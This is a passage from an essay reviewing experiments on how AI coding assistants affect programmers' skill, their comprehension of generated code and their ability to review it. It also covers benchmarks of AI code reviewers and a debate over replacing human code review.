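A newer experiment suggests the opposite. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 59 computer science students in Sydney half an hour to do three small programming tasks in C, and analysed the results of 55. About half could use ChatGPT, this time running on GPT-4.5, and the others could use Google with its AI features switched off. The students then answered ten questions from memory, and answered them again two days later.

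The ChatGPT group wrote much better programs, scoring 89% against 69%, but remembered less, scoring 41% against 53% straight away and 39% against 52% after two days. A lecturer who marked only the programs would have concluded that the ChatGPT group had learned more. The gap in memory was about 0.7 standard deviations, nearly the same as in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Neither group forgot faster than the other, so the difference arose during the half hour of programming.

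However, only some of the quiz questions covered general concepts, while others asked about details of the student's own solution. The first of these asked students to recall a line they had submitted, and 85% of those without AI could do so, compared with 48% of those with it. Remembering a line of your own code is closer to code comprehension than to programming skill, and nobody tested whether the students without AI would write better C on a new problem a week later.

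The students without ChatGPT had also worked longer, about 24 minutes against 16. Bergh and Vassar deliberately didn't adjust for this, because saving time is part of what ChatGPT does. That is the right choice for studying what happens when students have ChatGPT, but it leaves open whether the ChatGPT group would have remembered as much as the others if they had spent the spare eight minutes going over the code.

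### Time, pay and the temptation to delegate

Whether people could finish early seems to matter a good deal. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Most used all the time, with or without AI. The students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068). The students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching.

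The gene-editing study tested essay writing rather than programming, but it fixed the time, as did the German laboratory experiments, which found no harm. In Sydney, students could stop when they had finished, and those with ChatGPT stopped much earlier. Time can't fully explain the differences in learning, though, because the two groups in Shen and Tamkin's trial took nearly the same time overall and the AI users still learned less. They spent much less of that time actively coding.

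The trials also differed in what participants were rewarded for. The German students earned a euro for every question they solved on the final test, and Contractor and Reyes gave lottery tickets for correct answers. The programmers learning Trio got a flat fee and were told to hurry, and the students in Sydney got a voucher for their time. People with AI learned at least as much as people without it in the two trials that rewarded correct answers, and less in the other two.

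Four trials are far too few to settle this, and they differ in many other ways. For instance, the German students without ChatGPT couldn't search the web, which makes the AI look better. But the explanation is plausible. People paid for what they know at the end have a reason to ask the assistant why the code works, while people paid to finish have a reason to paste it in and move on. An engineer with a deadline is much closer to the second group.

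Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on learning with AI, in coding and in subjects from mathematics to medicine. On average, AI raised scores on unaided tests by 0.19 standard deviations, so Shen and Tamkin's result is not a general law about AI and learning. But many of the systems researchers have tested were tutors that hold back answers, which a coding agent at work doesn't do.

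Some researchers have randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same AI, which was not done for the six patterns. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four of them steering people towards working through the material raised their later test scores. In one of the other two, written guidance got students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results. A manager's memo on thoughtful AI use may therefore not be enough.

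## Experiments on understanding code the AI wrote for you

The Trio quiz tested whether programmers had learned something they could use in other programs. Several recent experiments have instead tested how well people understand code they produced with AI, usually a few minutes after they finished it.

### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

Engineers call a lack of this understanding cognitive debt or comprehension debt. Both names come from technical debt, Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for releasing immature code quickly and doing extra work later. Unlike technical debt, which is in the code, cognitive debt is a gap in people's understanding, so a team can own a tidy program that none of its members understands.

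*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses "cognitive debt" to mean the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) defines it as the gap between what an individual or team understands about their software and what they need to understand to work on it now or later. By this definition, an engineer has no debt on code that nobody will touch again, and she doesn't need to understand the billing system if a colleague does.

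Other writers use these terms differently. Some reserve "comprehension debt" for individuals and "cognitive debt" for teams. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 20 people who build coding agents and a survey of 80 more, uses "comprehension debt" for code that arrives faster than developers can understand and review it. Kosmyna and colleagues used "cognitive debt" in an earlier experiment that recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays with ChatGPT. There it meant a drop in the writers' own mental engagement, which is closer to losing a skill than to not knowing a program.

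Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by working engineers, and the remedies in them also differ for maintaining skill and for rebuilding understanding. At least one article recommends coding regularly without AI to maintain programming skill. To rebuild understanding that a team has lost, engineers mostly suggest working on the code in question, for example by refactoring it (reorganising it without changing what it does), walking colleagues through it, or retyping and discussing a complicated AI-written algorithm in pairs. These suggestions come from experience, and Tavantzis and colleagues didn't test them.

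The term "cognitive debt" also suggests a problem that grows. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) reviews 155 sources on programming by prompt and how developers' work is changing. About a quarter of them report cognitive debt, but they don't show how it develops over time. The experiments don't either, since nearly all test people only once, on the same day.

### Finding faults in code you have just produced

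*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes closest to measuring what a reviewer does. In the experiment, 35 people looked for seeded faults in code they had written themselves, code they had produced with an AI chat, and code they had never seen. The participants were students, university staff and professional developers, and all knew at least basic Java.

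Each participant got three small tasks, each requiring one Java method. One method removed the last line break from a text, one turned a percentage into a grade, and one calculated an invoice from the customer type and order size. Participants did one task by hand and one with the chat, and for the third they only read the description. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, so that an easy task wouldn't favour one condition. Because everyone worked under all three conditions (a crossover design), the researchers could compare each person's results across conditions, which matters when some participants program much better than others.

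The chat ran on Qwen3-32B, which the researchers hosted on their own machine. Participants read the task and said they were ready before they learned whether they could use the chat. Their code then had to pass a set of tests, and if it failed, they got a hint and tried again. They didn't know they would later have to look for faults, so they had no special reason to study the code.

After a short interview, the experimenter put four faults into each participant's two methods, and participants also received a ready-made solution to the third task with five faults in it. These faults are called mutations, small changes that leave the code able to run but make it do the wrong thing. The experimenter used five kinds:

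- adding or subtracting one, as in the billing function
- altering a condition, for example by reversing it
- changing the arithmetic, such as a plus to a minus
- swapping one named value for another, such as one customer type for another
- changing the order of decisions, for example by turning an `else if` into an `if`

The last kind is easy to overlook. The grade method below is an illustration, not code from the experiment:

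```java
String grade = "F";
if (percent >= 90) {
    grade = "A";
}
if (percent >= 80) {        // originally: else if
    grade = "B";
} else if (percent >= 70) {
    grade = "C";
}
return grade;
```

With the original `else if`, the program stops checking once it has found the right grade. Without the `else`, a student with 95% gets an A, and then the next check replaces it with a B. Nobody can get an A, but every other grade is still correct. One run with 95 would have exposed the fault, but participants had to find the faults by reading the code.

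| Code | Faults found | Average time | Lines marked wrongly | Share of finds from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 124 of 140 (89%) | 2 min 3 s | 3 of 127 | 59% |
| Produced with the chat | 112 of 140 (80%) | 2 min 33 s | 4 of 116 | 34% |
| Never seen before | 117 of 175 (67%) | 4 min 8 s | 17 of 134 | not applicable |

People finished 20% sooner and found 11% more of the faults with their own code than with code from the AI chat. That was 12 extra faults across 35 people, or about one for every three.

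Oertel and colleagues tested these two figures for statistical significance only in combination, as the average number of seconds a person took per fault found, adjusted for the task, the order and the participant's background. The adjusted averages were 32.5 seconds for hand-written code, 41.6 for the chat's code and 87.2 for unseen code, and all the differences were significant. People needed 22% less time per fault with their own code than with the chat's (p = 0.043, 95% interval about 1% to 38%), and 52% less with the chat's code than with unseen code (p < 0.001, interval about 40% to 62%). So there is strong evidence that prompting for code teaches people something about it, but only borderline evidence that writing it teaches them more.

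Seconds per fault is also an awkward measure of review performance. Someone who finds two of the four faults in a minute averages 30 seconds per fault, while someone who finds all four in two and a half minutes averages 37.5 and looks worse, though most teams would rather have the second reviewer.

### Remembering the code or understanding it

For each fault they found, participants said whether they had remembered the original code or had to think. If the shares in the table apply to the totals, they found roughly 74 faults from memory and 50 in some other way in hand-written code, compared with roughly 38 from memory and 74 in some other way in the chat's code. Memory seems to account for the whole advantage of writing by hand, though people who remembered a line might have worked out the fault anyway.

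The experiment differs from code review because the participants' code was correct when they submitted it and the experimenter broke it afterwards. Anyone who remembered writing `else if` could notice that it was missing. When a coding agent makes a mistake in a new feature, the reviewer has no earlier correct version to remember. Memory would help more when an agent edits code the reviewer once wrote, but a pull request already shows which lines have changed.

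Some of the advantage may still come from understanding the code. Five participants thought the mistakes they made while programming showed them where to look for faults. This fits the explanation suggested for the Trio quiz, that people without AI learned more because they had more errors to fix.

Participants also programmed faster with the chat, taking an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds compared with 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. They then took half a minute longer to look for faults. Oertel and colleagues describe the debt as small and quickly repaid. That is a fair description of the time, but participants also missed 28 of 140 faults in the chat's code, compared with 16 in their own. Saving ten minutes would not be worth missing an extra fault that stops a company billing some of its customers.

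Programming ability made a bigger difference than who wrote the code. Participants had rated their own general coding ability from 1 to 5, and each extra point was associated with 37% less time per fault. This supports the claim that finding faults depends on coding skill, although self-ratings may be inaccurate. After adjusting for the ratings, each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time per fault. I doubt that experience makes people worse at this, and a few unusual participants out of 35 could produce such a result.

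How people used the chat may also matter. Participants whose final code came mostly from the chat took longer per fault, as did those who pasted the task description into their prompts. The researchers added this analysis afterwards, and participants chose how to use the chat. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

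The results for unseen code are the best guide to how well engineers review code written by a colleague's agent. People missed a third of the faults in the unseen code, although they knew it contained some and the methods were short. If an engineer spent an AI-free session writing part of the real system, that part would be hand-written code for them instead of unseen code.

### A game built by an agent

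In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that edits the files itself, whereas with a chat the programmer has to copy code into the project and make it fit. They gave 54 computer science students at two American colleges up to 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a web version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column.

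Both groups had AI running on GPT-4.1. One group used an agent that changed their code, summarised its changes and let them accept or reject each edit. The other group had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Balepur and colleagues compared a lot of AI help with a little, instead of with none, because people in no-AI groups often use AI anyway (non-compliance).

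Before starting, students took a 12-question quiz on the languages used to build websites, to measure their coding skill. Afterwards they answered 12 multiple-choice questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. A language model wrote the questions for each student's program, and the researchers checked samples of them. The agent group built better games but knew less about them.

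| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | < 0.001 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.916 |

The largest gap was in recognising their own code, where agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Both snippets did the same thing, so this mostly tested their memory for wording. The gap in explaining what a piece of code was for is more serious, because an engineer who can't say what a function does can hardly judge whether it works properly.

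The questions about changes were the closest to review, and the two groups did equally well on them. One was about what would happen if the loop that draws the board skipped its last row, which is much the same mistake as losing customer 201. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understand how the website behaves without knowing the code. But both groups got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so they can't have been very easy. Each student answered only about three of them, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

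The agent group also had more to remember. Their JavaScript files, which contained most of the game's logic, averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot group. Students got no questions about parts of the game they hadn't attempted. The researchers found that the quality of a student's first game barely predicted comprehension, so these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

### Why the agent users' advantage reverses

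Finally, students had 20 minutes to extend their games, and everyone now had only the chatbot. They had to add a way of winning by taking all four corners, colour the symbols, and add a reset button. Students who had used the agent earlier scored about 4 percentage points higher after adjusting for their quiz scores, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.712).

Two opposite effects seem to explain this small difference. Agent users started with better games. Students whose first game was broken lost marks before adding anything, because six of the 12 criteria for the extension counted as failed if the game had no working way to place symbols or detect a win. But agent users also understood their code less, which made it harder to change. The researchers estimated that the better starting code raised scores by about 18 points and the weaker comprehension lowered them by about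 20. The remaining effect was about 6 points in the agent's favour, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

Controlling for initial accuracy means comparing students whose first games were equally good. This removes the 18 points and leaves the effect of weaker comprehension, which on these figures puts agent users roughly 14 points behind. The result makes sense because, if two engineers inherit equally good code, the one who knows it better will presumably extend it faster.

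But the reversal is less certain than the experiment's other results, because the researchers assigned students to the agent or the chatbot at random but couldn't randomise the quality of their first games. A student who built an excellent game with only five-line snippets was probably a better programmer than a typical agent user with the same score, and a 12-question quiz can adjust for only part of that difference. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect ability. Randomisation does support the finding that the two groups extended their games about equally well.

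### What prior skill predicted

Among students using the chatbot, those with higher scores on the opening quiz built better games. Among agent users, quiz scores made no difference to the first game because nearly everyone built a good one. But in both groups, students with higher quiz scores understood their code better. In a statistical model, quiz score and type of AI together explained about 40% of the variation in comprehension.

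This bears on whether reviewers need unaided skill, because the students who knew more about web programming ended up knowing more about the code even though the agent wrote nearly all of it. If the same holds at work, a company can't tell from the quality of agents' output which of its engineers could explain it. A decline in skill would also go unnoticed as long as the agent kept getting things right.

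The finding has two weaknesses as evidence for AI-free practice. The opening quiz and the later questions were both multiple-choice tests about web code, so students who are good at one would be expected to do well on the other. The experiment also compared students who already differed in skill, rather than following skilled students as their skill faded, so it doesn't show that an engineer who stops coding will understand less of the code an agent writes for her.

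Balepur and colleagues also looked at how agent users handled the edits, but the groups were too small for firm conclusions. The seven students who accepted changes file by file at least some of the time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who let changes through automatically by sending another prompt averaged 62%. The file-by-file group had also scored higher on the opening quiz. Their comprehension average was still below the chatbot group's, which was roughly 85%, so careful checking may not fully replace writing code.

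Students noticed the problem themselves. Agent users rated their understanding of their code lower, and across both groups these ratings matched students' scores fairly well. They still preferred the agent for new tasks. One who rarely reviewed its changes knew this would be "detrimental in the long run", and another asked what the point was of learning all this when AI could build it.

### Smaller studies

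Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found no significant difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. They gave 15 graduate students an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. The students had 30 minutes to add a feature without AI, then 30 minutes to add a similar one with GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it.

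After each feature, the students answered questions about the application. They scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it (p = 0.59), with eight doing worse with Copilot and seven doing better. With so few students, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Everyone worked without Copilot first, and Qiao and colleagues point out that students should have known the application better by the second round, which would have raised the scores with Copilot. The students may also have been tired after more than an hour, which would have lowered those scores.

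The result was milder than in the zic-zac-zoe experiment, probably because the questions were mostly about existing code. Copilot hadn't written that code, and students had to read some of it in either case. Using an agent may therefore reduce people's knowledge of the code it adds more than their knowledge of the surrounding code.

One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 out of 15 for comprehension. The student described the work as copying and pasting Copilot's first solution, which was correct. After writing or inserting code, students with above-average comprehension went back to look at the code about 11 times each, compared with about twice for the others. Checking may have helped them understand the application, or they may have checked more because they understood enough to know what to look for.

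Two papers describe a 2026 study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues differently. Oertel and colleagues report that it found no major difference in comprehension between people working with and without AI. Tavantzis and colleagues emphasise that participants who let the AI steer could finish their tasks but were significantly worse at explaining their work and applying their knowledge elsewhere. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an average can hide a group that does badly. But participants chose how they worked, so the caution about the six patterns in the Trio trial applies here too.

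A better display might help people keep up with the code their agents write. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows a live map of a program's parts and marks the ones the agent has just changed. Sixteen developers completed three tasks with the same agent, half with the map and half with only a chat. Both groups scored about the same on the main comprehension test. The developers with the map said more about how the parts were related, trusted the agent less and found the work more mentally demanding, which may be a good sign in a reviewer. Eight people per group is too few to tell whether the map would help reviewers miss fewer faults.

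### Larger programs, stronger agents and longer gaps

All the participants in the game and sports-application experiments were students, as were many in the mutation experiment. Professionals know more, so they might understand generated code better after a quick read. They also review far more of it, in systems much larger than a single Java method or a 125-line game. Three participants in the mutation experiment noticed little or no difference on such small tasks but expected one on larger tasks.

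The AI models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, were also weak by the standards of late 2026, as both date from the spring of 2025. When Oertel and colleagues gave their model only the description of the grade task, its first attempt failed in all ten trials. Participants therefore had to find out what was wrong and ask again, and some probably learned how the code worked in the process. Today's agents would get such a task right at once and test it themselves. The engineer would then understand the result about as well as people understood the unseen code, in which they found only 67% of the faults. But the code would have fewer faults. Whether the agent's accuracy makes up for the engineer's weaker understanding will depend on the work, and nobody has measured this with current agents.

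The timing of the tests probably exaggerates the advantage of writing by hand. People looked for faults within an hour or two of writing the code, while they still remembered it. Engineers often return to code after months, and by then they may have forgotten their own work almost as thoroughly as the agent's. Of these experiments with programmers' own code, only the Sydney one described earlier included a delayed test, and the delay was only two days.

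## Experiments on reviewing AI-written code

A reviewer who didn't help produce a change may miss a fault because she skims past the faulty line or because she reads it carefully and thinks it is fine. AI-free practice might help her recognize faults in the lines she reads carefully, but it does little to stop her from skimming.

### Longer looks at code labelled as AI-written

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to test whether software engineers read code differently when they think AI wrote it. The 32 participants worked at 20 organisations and averaged seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes per file. They wrote comments and then approved the change or asked for corrections.

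People had written all the code, which the researchers took from two popular open-source projects, using versions that predate GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. They marked some passages as the work of CodeForgeAI, an invented tool, and added a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. They showed each passage with the label to some participants and without it to others, so they could measure the label's effect separately from any real difference between human and AI code.

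The eye tracker recorded fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot for more than a fifth of a second, and the jumps between them. Participants spent longer fixating on labelled code, especially when it was complex. The label added about 5 seconds to the roughly 15 they spent on a six-line passage, and 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a 25-line passage. The jumps were about the same length with or without the label. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers gave labelled code more time but didn't read it more thoroughly.

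This doesn't match what the participants said. Many believed they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they had spent more time on it. Another 20 said they had treated all the code alike, but they too tended to give the labelled passages or the prompt some extra attention. In a survey, engineers could therefore overstate or understate how carefully they review AI-written code.

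The length of the jumps is only an indirect measure of care. Someone who reads a passage twice makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once at the same pace, but most people would call the double reading more thorough. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which reviewers who fixated longer on faulty code found more bugs. The extra time may have helped, but their own experiment didn't measure how many faults participants found. The researchers planted faults in all four files but told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed.

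Twelve participants said they looked for different things in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI expected few logical errors and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. An engineer who has had good experiences with an agent may therefore stop checking for logical errors, the faults that matter most, even if she still reads every line. Some participants instead compared the code with the prompt to check that the tool had done what its user wanted. That seems a good habit, and it doesn't require much skill at writing code.

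### Reviewing with an AI's comments in view

Many engineers now see an AI's review before they start their own. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects them. The 29 participants had programmed for 11 years on average, and all but one were working developers. They reviewed small Java or Python programs to which the researchers had added a total of 48 problems. Most of the problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it do the wrong thing.

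Each participant did up to three reviews. In one they worked alone, and in another they started from a review by GPT-4. In the third they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this review and presented it as the AI's.

Reviewers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments also found 50%, although those comments already covered 42% on average. If GPT-4 and a person working alone had missed problems independently, together they would have found about 70%. Both probably missed some of the same hard problems, but the reviewers still added few planted problems to GPT-4's list.

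Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments seem to have stayed close to the lines it had pointed out. Between them they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for reviewers working alone. They reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the additional problems that GPT-4 raised as less serious than the planted ones. GPT-4 also missed some serious faults, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

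The AI's comments didn't save time either, even when they listed every planted problem, because reviewers still had to check each one against the code.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one would have given reviewers better comments. The experiment was also so small that GPT-4's comments could have roughly halved or doubled a reviewer's odds of finding a given problem without the researchers detecting it. People, not AI, had written the programs. But reviewers will probably still follow a better AI's comments, and the faults it misses will then get even less attention.

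Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted her own. The flight-simulator experiments on complacency support the same change, and it takes a team little effort. A day of coding by hand wouldn't have the same effect, because these reviewers already knew how to find problems on their own.

### How often reviewers recognise a fault

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion of a line or two. An assertion states a condition that must be true, and the program stops with an error if it isn't. Engineers use assertions in tests. The functions were correct, so participants only had to decide whether each assertion described its function correctly.

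One of the paper's examples concerns a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. With the names changed, the AI's assertion looks like this:

```python
assert not answer or any(
    abs(a - b) < limit
    for a in numbers
    for b in numbers
    if a != b
)
```

The assertion is supposed to check that when the function returns yes, at least one pair of numbers really is that close. But the condition `a != b` compares values rather than positions, so it skips two separate 5s as well as a number paired with itself. For the list `[5, 5]`, the function correctly returns yes, and the assertion stops the program. Like the stray `- 1` in the billing function, the mistake looks like a sensible precaution, in this case against comparing a number with itself.

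Each participant judged ten assertions, half of them wrong. Participants were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, where guessing would have given 50%. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

These programmers did better than guessing, accepting 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones, but the difference is too small to be much use in review. At these rates, a reviewer checking 100 assertions, 10 of them wrong, would accept about five of the wrong ones. She would object to the other five and to about 23 correct ones, so her colleagues would probably soon stop taking her objections seriously.

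Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. When an explanation was inaccurate or incomplete, the odds of a correct judgement were 42% lower than with an accurate one, and people were more confident than with no explanation. Agents usually describe their pull requests, so a reviewer who reads the description first may be more easily misled.

The assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers selected functions for which they had both a correct and a wrong one. The 49% therefore shows that experienced programmers can look straight at a short piece of wrong code and approve it, but not how many faults reviewers miss in current agents' code. People found more faults in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, 67% of those seeded in unseen Java methods, but they knew that the code contained faults.

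### Does writing code make better reviewers?

Researchers could test whether catching faults depends on unaided skill by asking engineers who still write code and similar engineers who have mostly stopped to find the same faults. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and this is the most important gap in the evidence for AI-free practice.

The closest substitute is years of experience, which doesn't predict much. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, more experienced developers were no more likely to find a given problem, but everyone had programmed for at least three years, so the experiment didn't test beginners. Extra years didn't help in Oertel and colleagues' experiment either, although higher self-rated ability did. Years of experience also don't show how much someone programs now. Danjou would count as one of the most experienced reviewers in any of these studies, although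 he no longer writes code.

Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals about how they check such code. The interviews should show why engineers choose particular checks, but the eye-tracking results give reason to doubt that they can show how well engineers carry out those checks.

### Not looking and not recognising

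A reviewer's detection rate is roughly the share of faulty lines she reads carefully multiplied by the share of those faults she recognises. Suppose she reads half of the changes carefully and recognises 60% of the faults in them, so she finds 30% of all faults. If AI-free practice raised her recognition to 70%, a large improvement, she would find 35%. If she instead read every change carefully, without any practice, she would find 60%.

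Experiments are a poor guide to how often reviewers look at code at work, because volunteers have agreed to review it and often know that someone is watching. In the eye-tracking experiment, a researcher sat in the room. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues that found many AI-written pull requests received no review. When people did get involved, they were often steering the agent rather than reviewing its work independently. As agents produce more code, reviewers will probably look at a smaller share of it.

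Experiments are better at measuring whether people can recognize a flaw, especially when participants have every reason to look for one. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) encouraged business users to distrust the AI's output and gave them an incentive to do so. People who miss a flaw under those conditions probably can't recognize it. Kaufman and Murali's participants also knew their only task was to judge the assertion, so most of their mistakes were probably failures of recognition too.

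AI-free practice could help with some of these failures. A programmer who has written a loop over pairs of numbers that failed on duplicates is more likely to question `a != b`. But she can't learn facts about the business this way, such as the payment service's limit of 100 customers.

### What automated reviewers catch and miss

If agents could find these faults reliably, it would matter much less whether people can. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this. A "lights-off" factory is a team in which AI both writes and reviews the code with little human supervision. The benchmark has 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each of which introduced a bug that someone later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers spotted half of these bugs before the code was merged, and the other half were found only afterwards.

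Each agent got the repository as it stood at the time and wrote a review without knowing there was a bug. The researchers then checked whether the known bug was among the agent's five most important comments.

| Model | Bugs that people caught in review | Bugs that people found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% |
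| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% |

The best result, averaged over both kinds of bug, rose from 48% with Opus 4.6 to 72% with Opus 5 in about five months. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

The agents did worse on large pull requests and on those that mixed different kinds of change. They were much better at finding bugs that were visible in the changed lines than bugs that depended on other files, on knowledge of the project or on running the program. Yang and colleagues also tested them on 800 pull requests from two very large private repositories at one company, and their performance fell by up to 25.5%. In the private repositories, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects, but this explained only about a fifth of the drop. The private code also can't have been in the models' training data, whereas some of the public code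 and its later fixes may have been.

Across six leading models, the agents opened the file with the bug in 96% of reviews, commented on that file in 80%, and correctly identified the bug in 56%. Most of the failures therefore came from not recognizing the bug in a file the agent had opened. In one pull request for Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both said that it worked. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, as Kaufman and Murali's results on poor explanations show.

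Reviewers can't detect some faults without knowledge from outside the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted bugs that broke the conventions of a particular field. One program scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, although either should have been enough. The AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how far they could infer the rule from the code. An engineer who knows aircraft maintenance would probably spot this bug even if she were out of practice with Python.

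The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, and Opus 5 made about six comments per review, so someone has to decide which to act on. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested different models on 47 changes with planted defects and 69 without. They caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and wrongly rejected between none and 40 of the clean changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects but also rejected the most clean changes, so an engineer relying on it would have had to recognise that it was wrong about more than half of the clean changes.

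People and agents also seem to notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested on the same pull requests, though about 40% of its additional suggestions were worthwhile. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, people did better on problems that make code hard to maintain, and agents did better on severe bugs. The agents' advantage on severe bugs may be partly an artefact, because the bugs counted as missed by people are ones that later caused enough trouble for someone to report and fix.

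### If agents take over review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues for replacing human reviewers, partly because he believes they approve agents' code when it looks right and the tests pass, so their review gives only an appearance of safety. He also thinks people can't keep up with the volume. He would have an independent agent review each change and keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

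The experiments support him on some points. Reviewers accepted half of the wrong assertions, and agents have improved very quickly at reviewing code. Another gain like the one from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 would leave little of the benchmark unsolved, although the remaining bugs are probably harder.

His evidence that agents are already good enough is weaker. The paper presents no new experiment and relies heavily on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix bugs that someone has already reported. Reviewers have to find the bugs themselves.

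Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook in review the kind of mistake it makes when writing. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for vulnerabilities in 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws, and they missed 19. Monperrus suggests having several different agents review each change and requiring them to agree. Yang and colleagues tried something similar by combining reviews from three models. This raised detection by only 1 to 4 percentage points compared with GPT-5.6 Sol alone and cost more than three times as much. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive review raised detection by 5 or 6 points at about the same cost.

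Yang and colleagues conclude that agents can work unsupervised only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. They estimate that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent 72%, and the two together 82%. But they built the benchmark so that half of its bugs were ones reviewers had caught, which is where the 50% comes from. The 82% adds the 64% of the other half that the agent caught, so it assumes that people working with an agent would still catch everything they had caught without one. Tufano and colleagues' reviewers did not. The benchmark's human reviews date from 2015 onwards, so most of its reviewers presumably still wrote their own code. Nobody knows how much a reviewer who has stopped writing code would add to a good agent.

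If Monperrus is right, far fewer engineers will need to practise for review. Those who remain will have a harder job, because they will mainly see the risky, unusual changes that agents can't settle. They will also lose the code-reading practice that comes from reviewing routine changes all day, so practice sessions may matter more for them than for today's reviewers. Yang and colleagues advise teams to check their review agents on a benchmark built from the team's own past bugs. Engineers could also review the old pull requests in that benchmark without AI, which would let them practise recognising faults more directly than writing new code does.

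## Records of programmers' work over months and years

Programmers leave records such as pull requests, submissions to practice sites, and the logs of their AI tools. These records cover thousands of people for years, including the months when they started using AI, so they could show a slow change in skill that an hour-long experiment would miss. Most of these people also weren't taking part in an experiment.

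The records rarely prove that AI caused a change, because engineers choose whether and how much to use it. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) uses 43 weeks of data on 16,223 engineers at Microsoft. Heavy users may differ from light users in skill, role or team, so the study compares each engineer with herself in different weeks. An engineer may also use Copilot most in her busiest weeks, so the study adjusts for the time she spent coding.

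Comparisons are better when an outside event decides who has AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research on the work of 36,000 GitHub users when ChatGPT was unavailable. Experienced developers were about as productive overall but slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging, while less experienced developers produced more and better work. The experienced developers may have debugged more slowly because they had lost some skill, or just because they were missing a useful tool.

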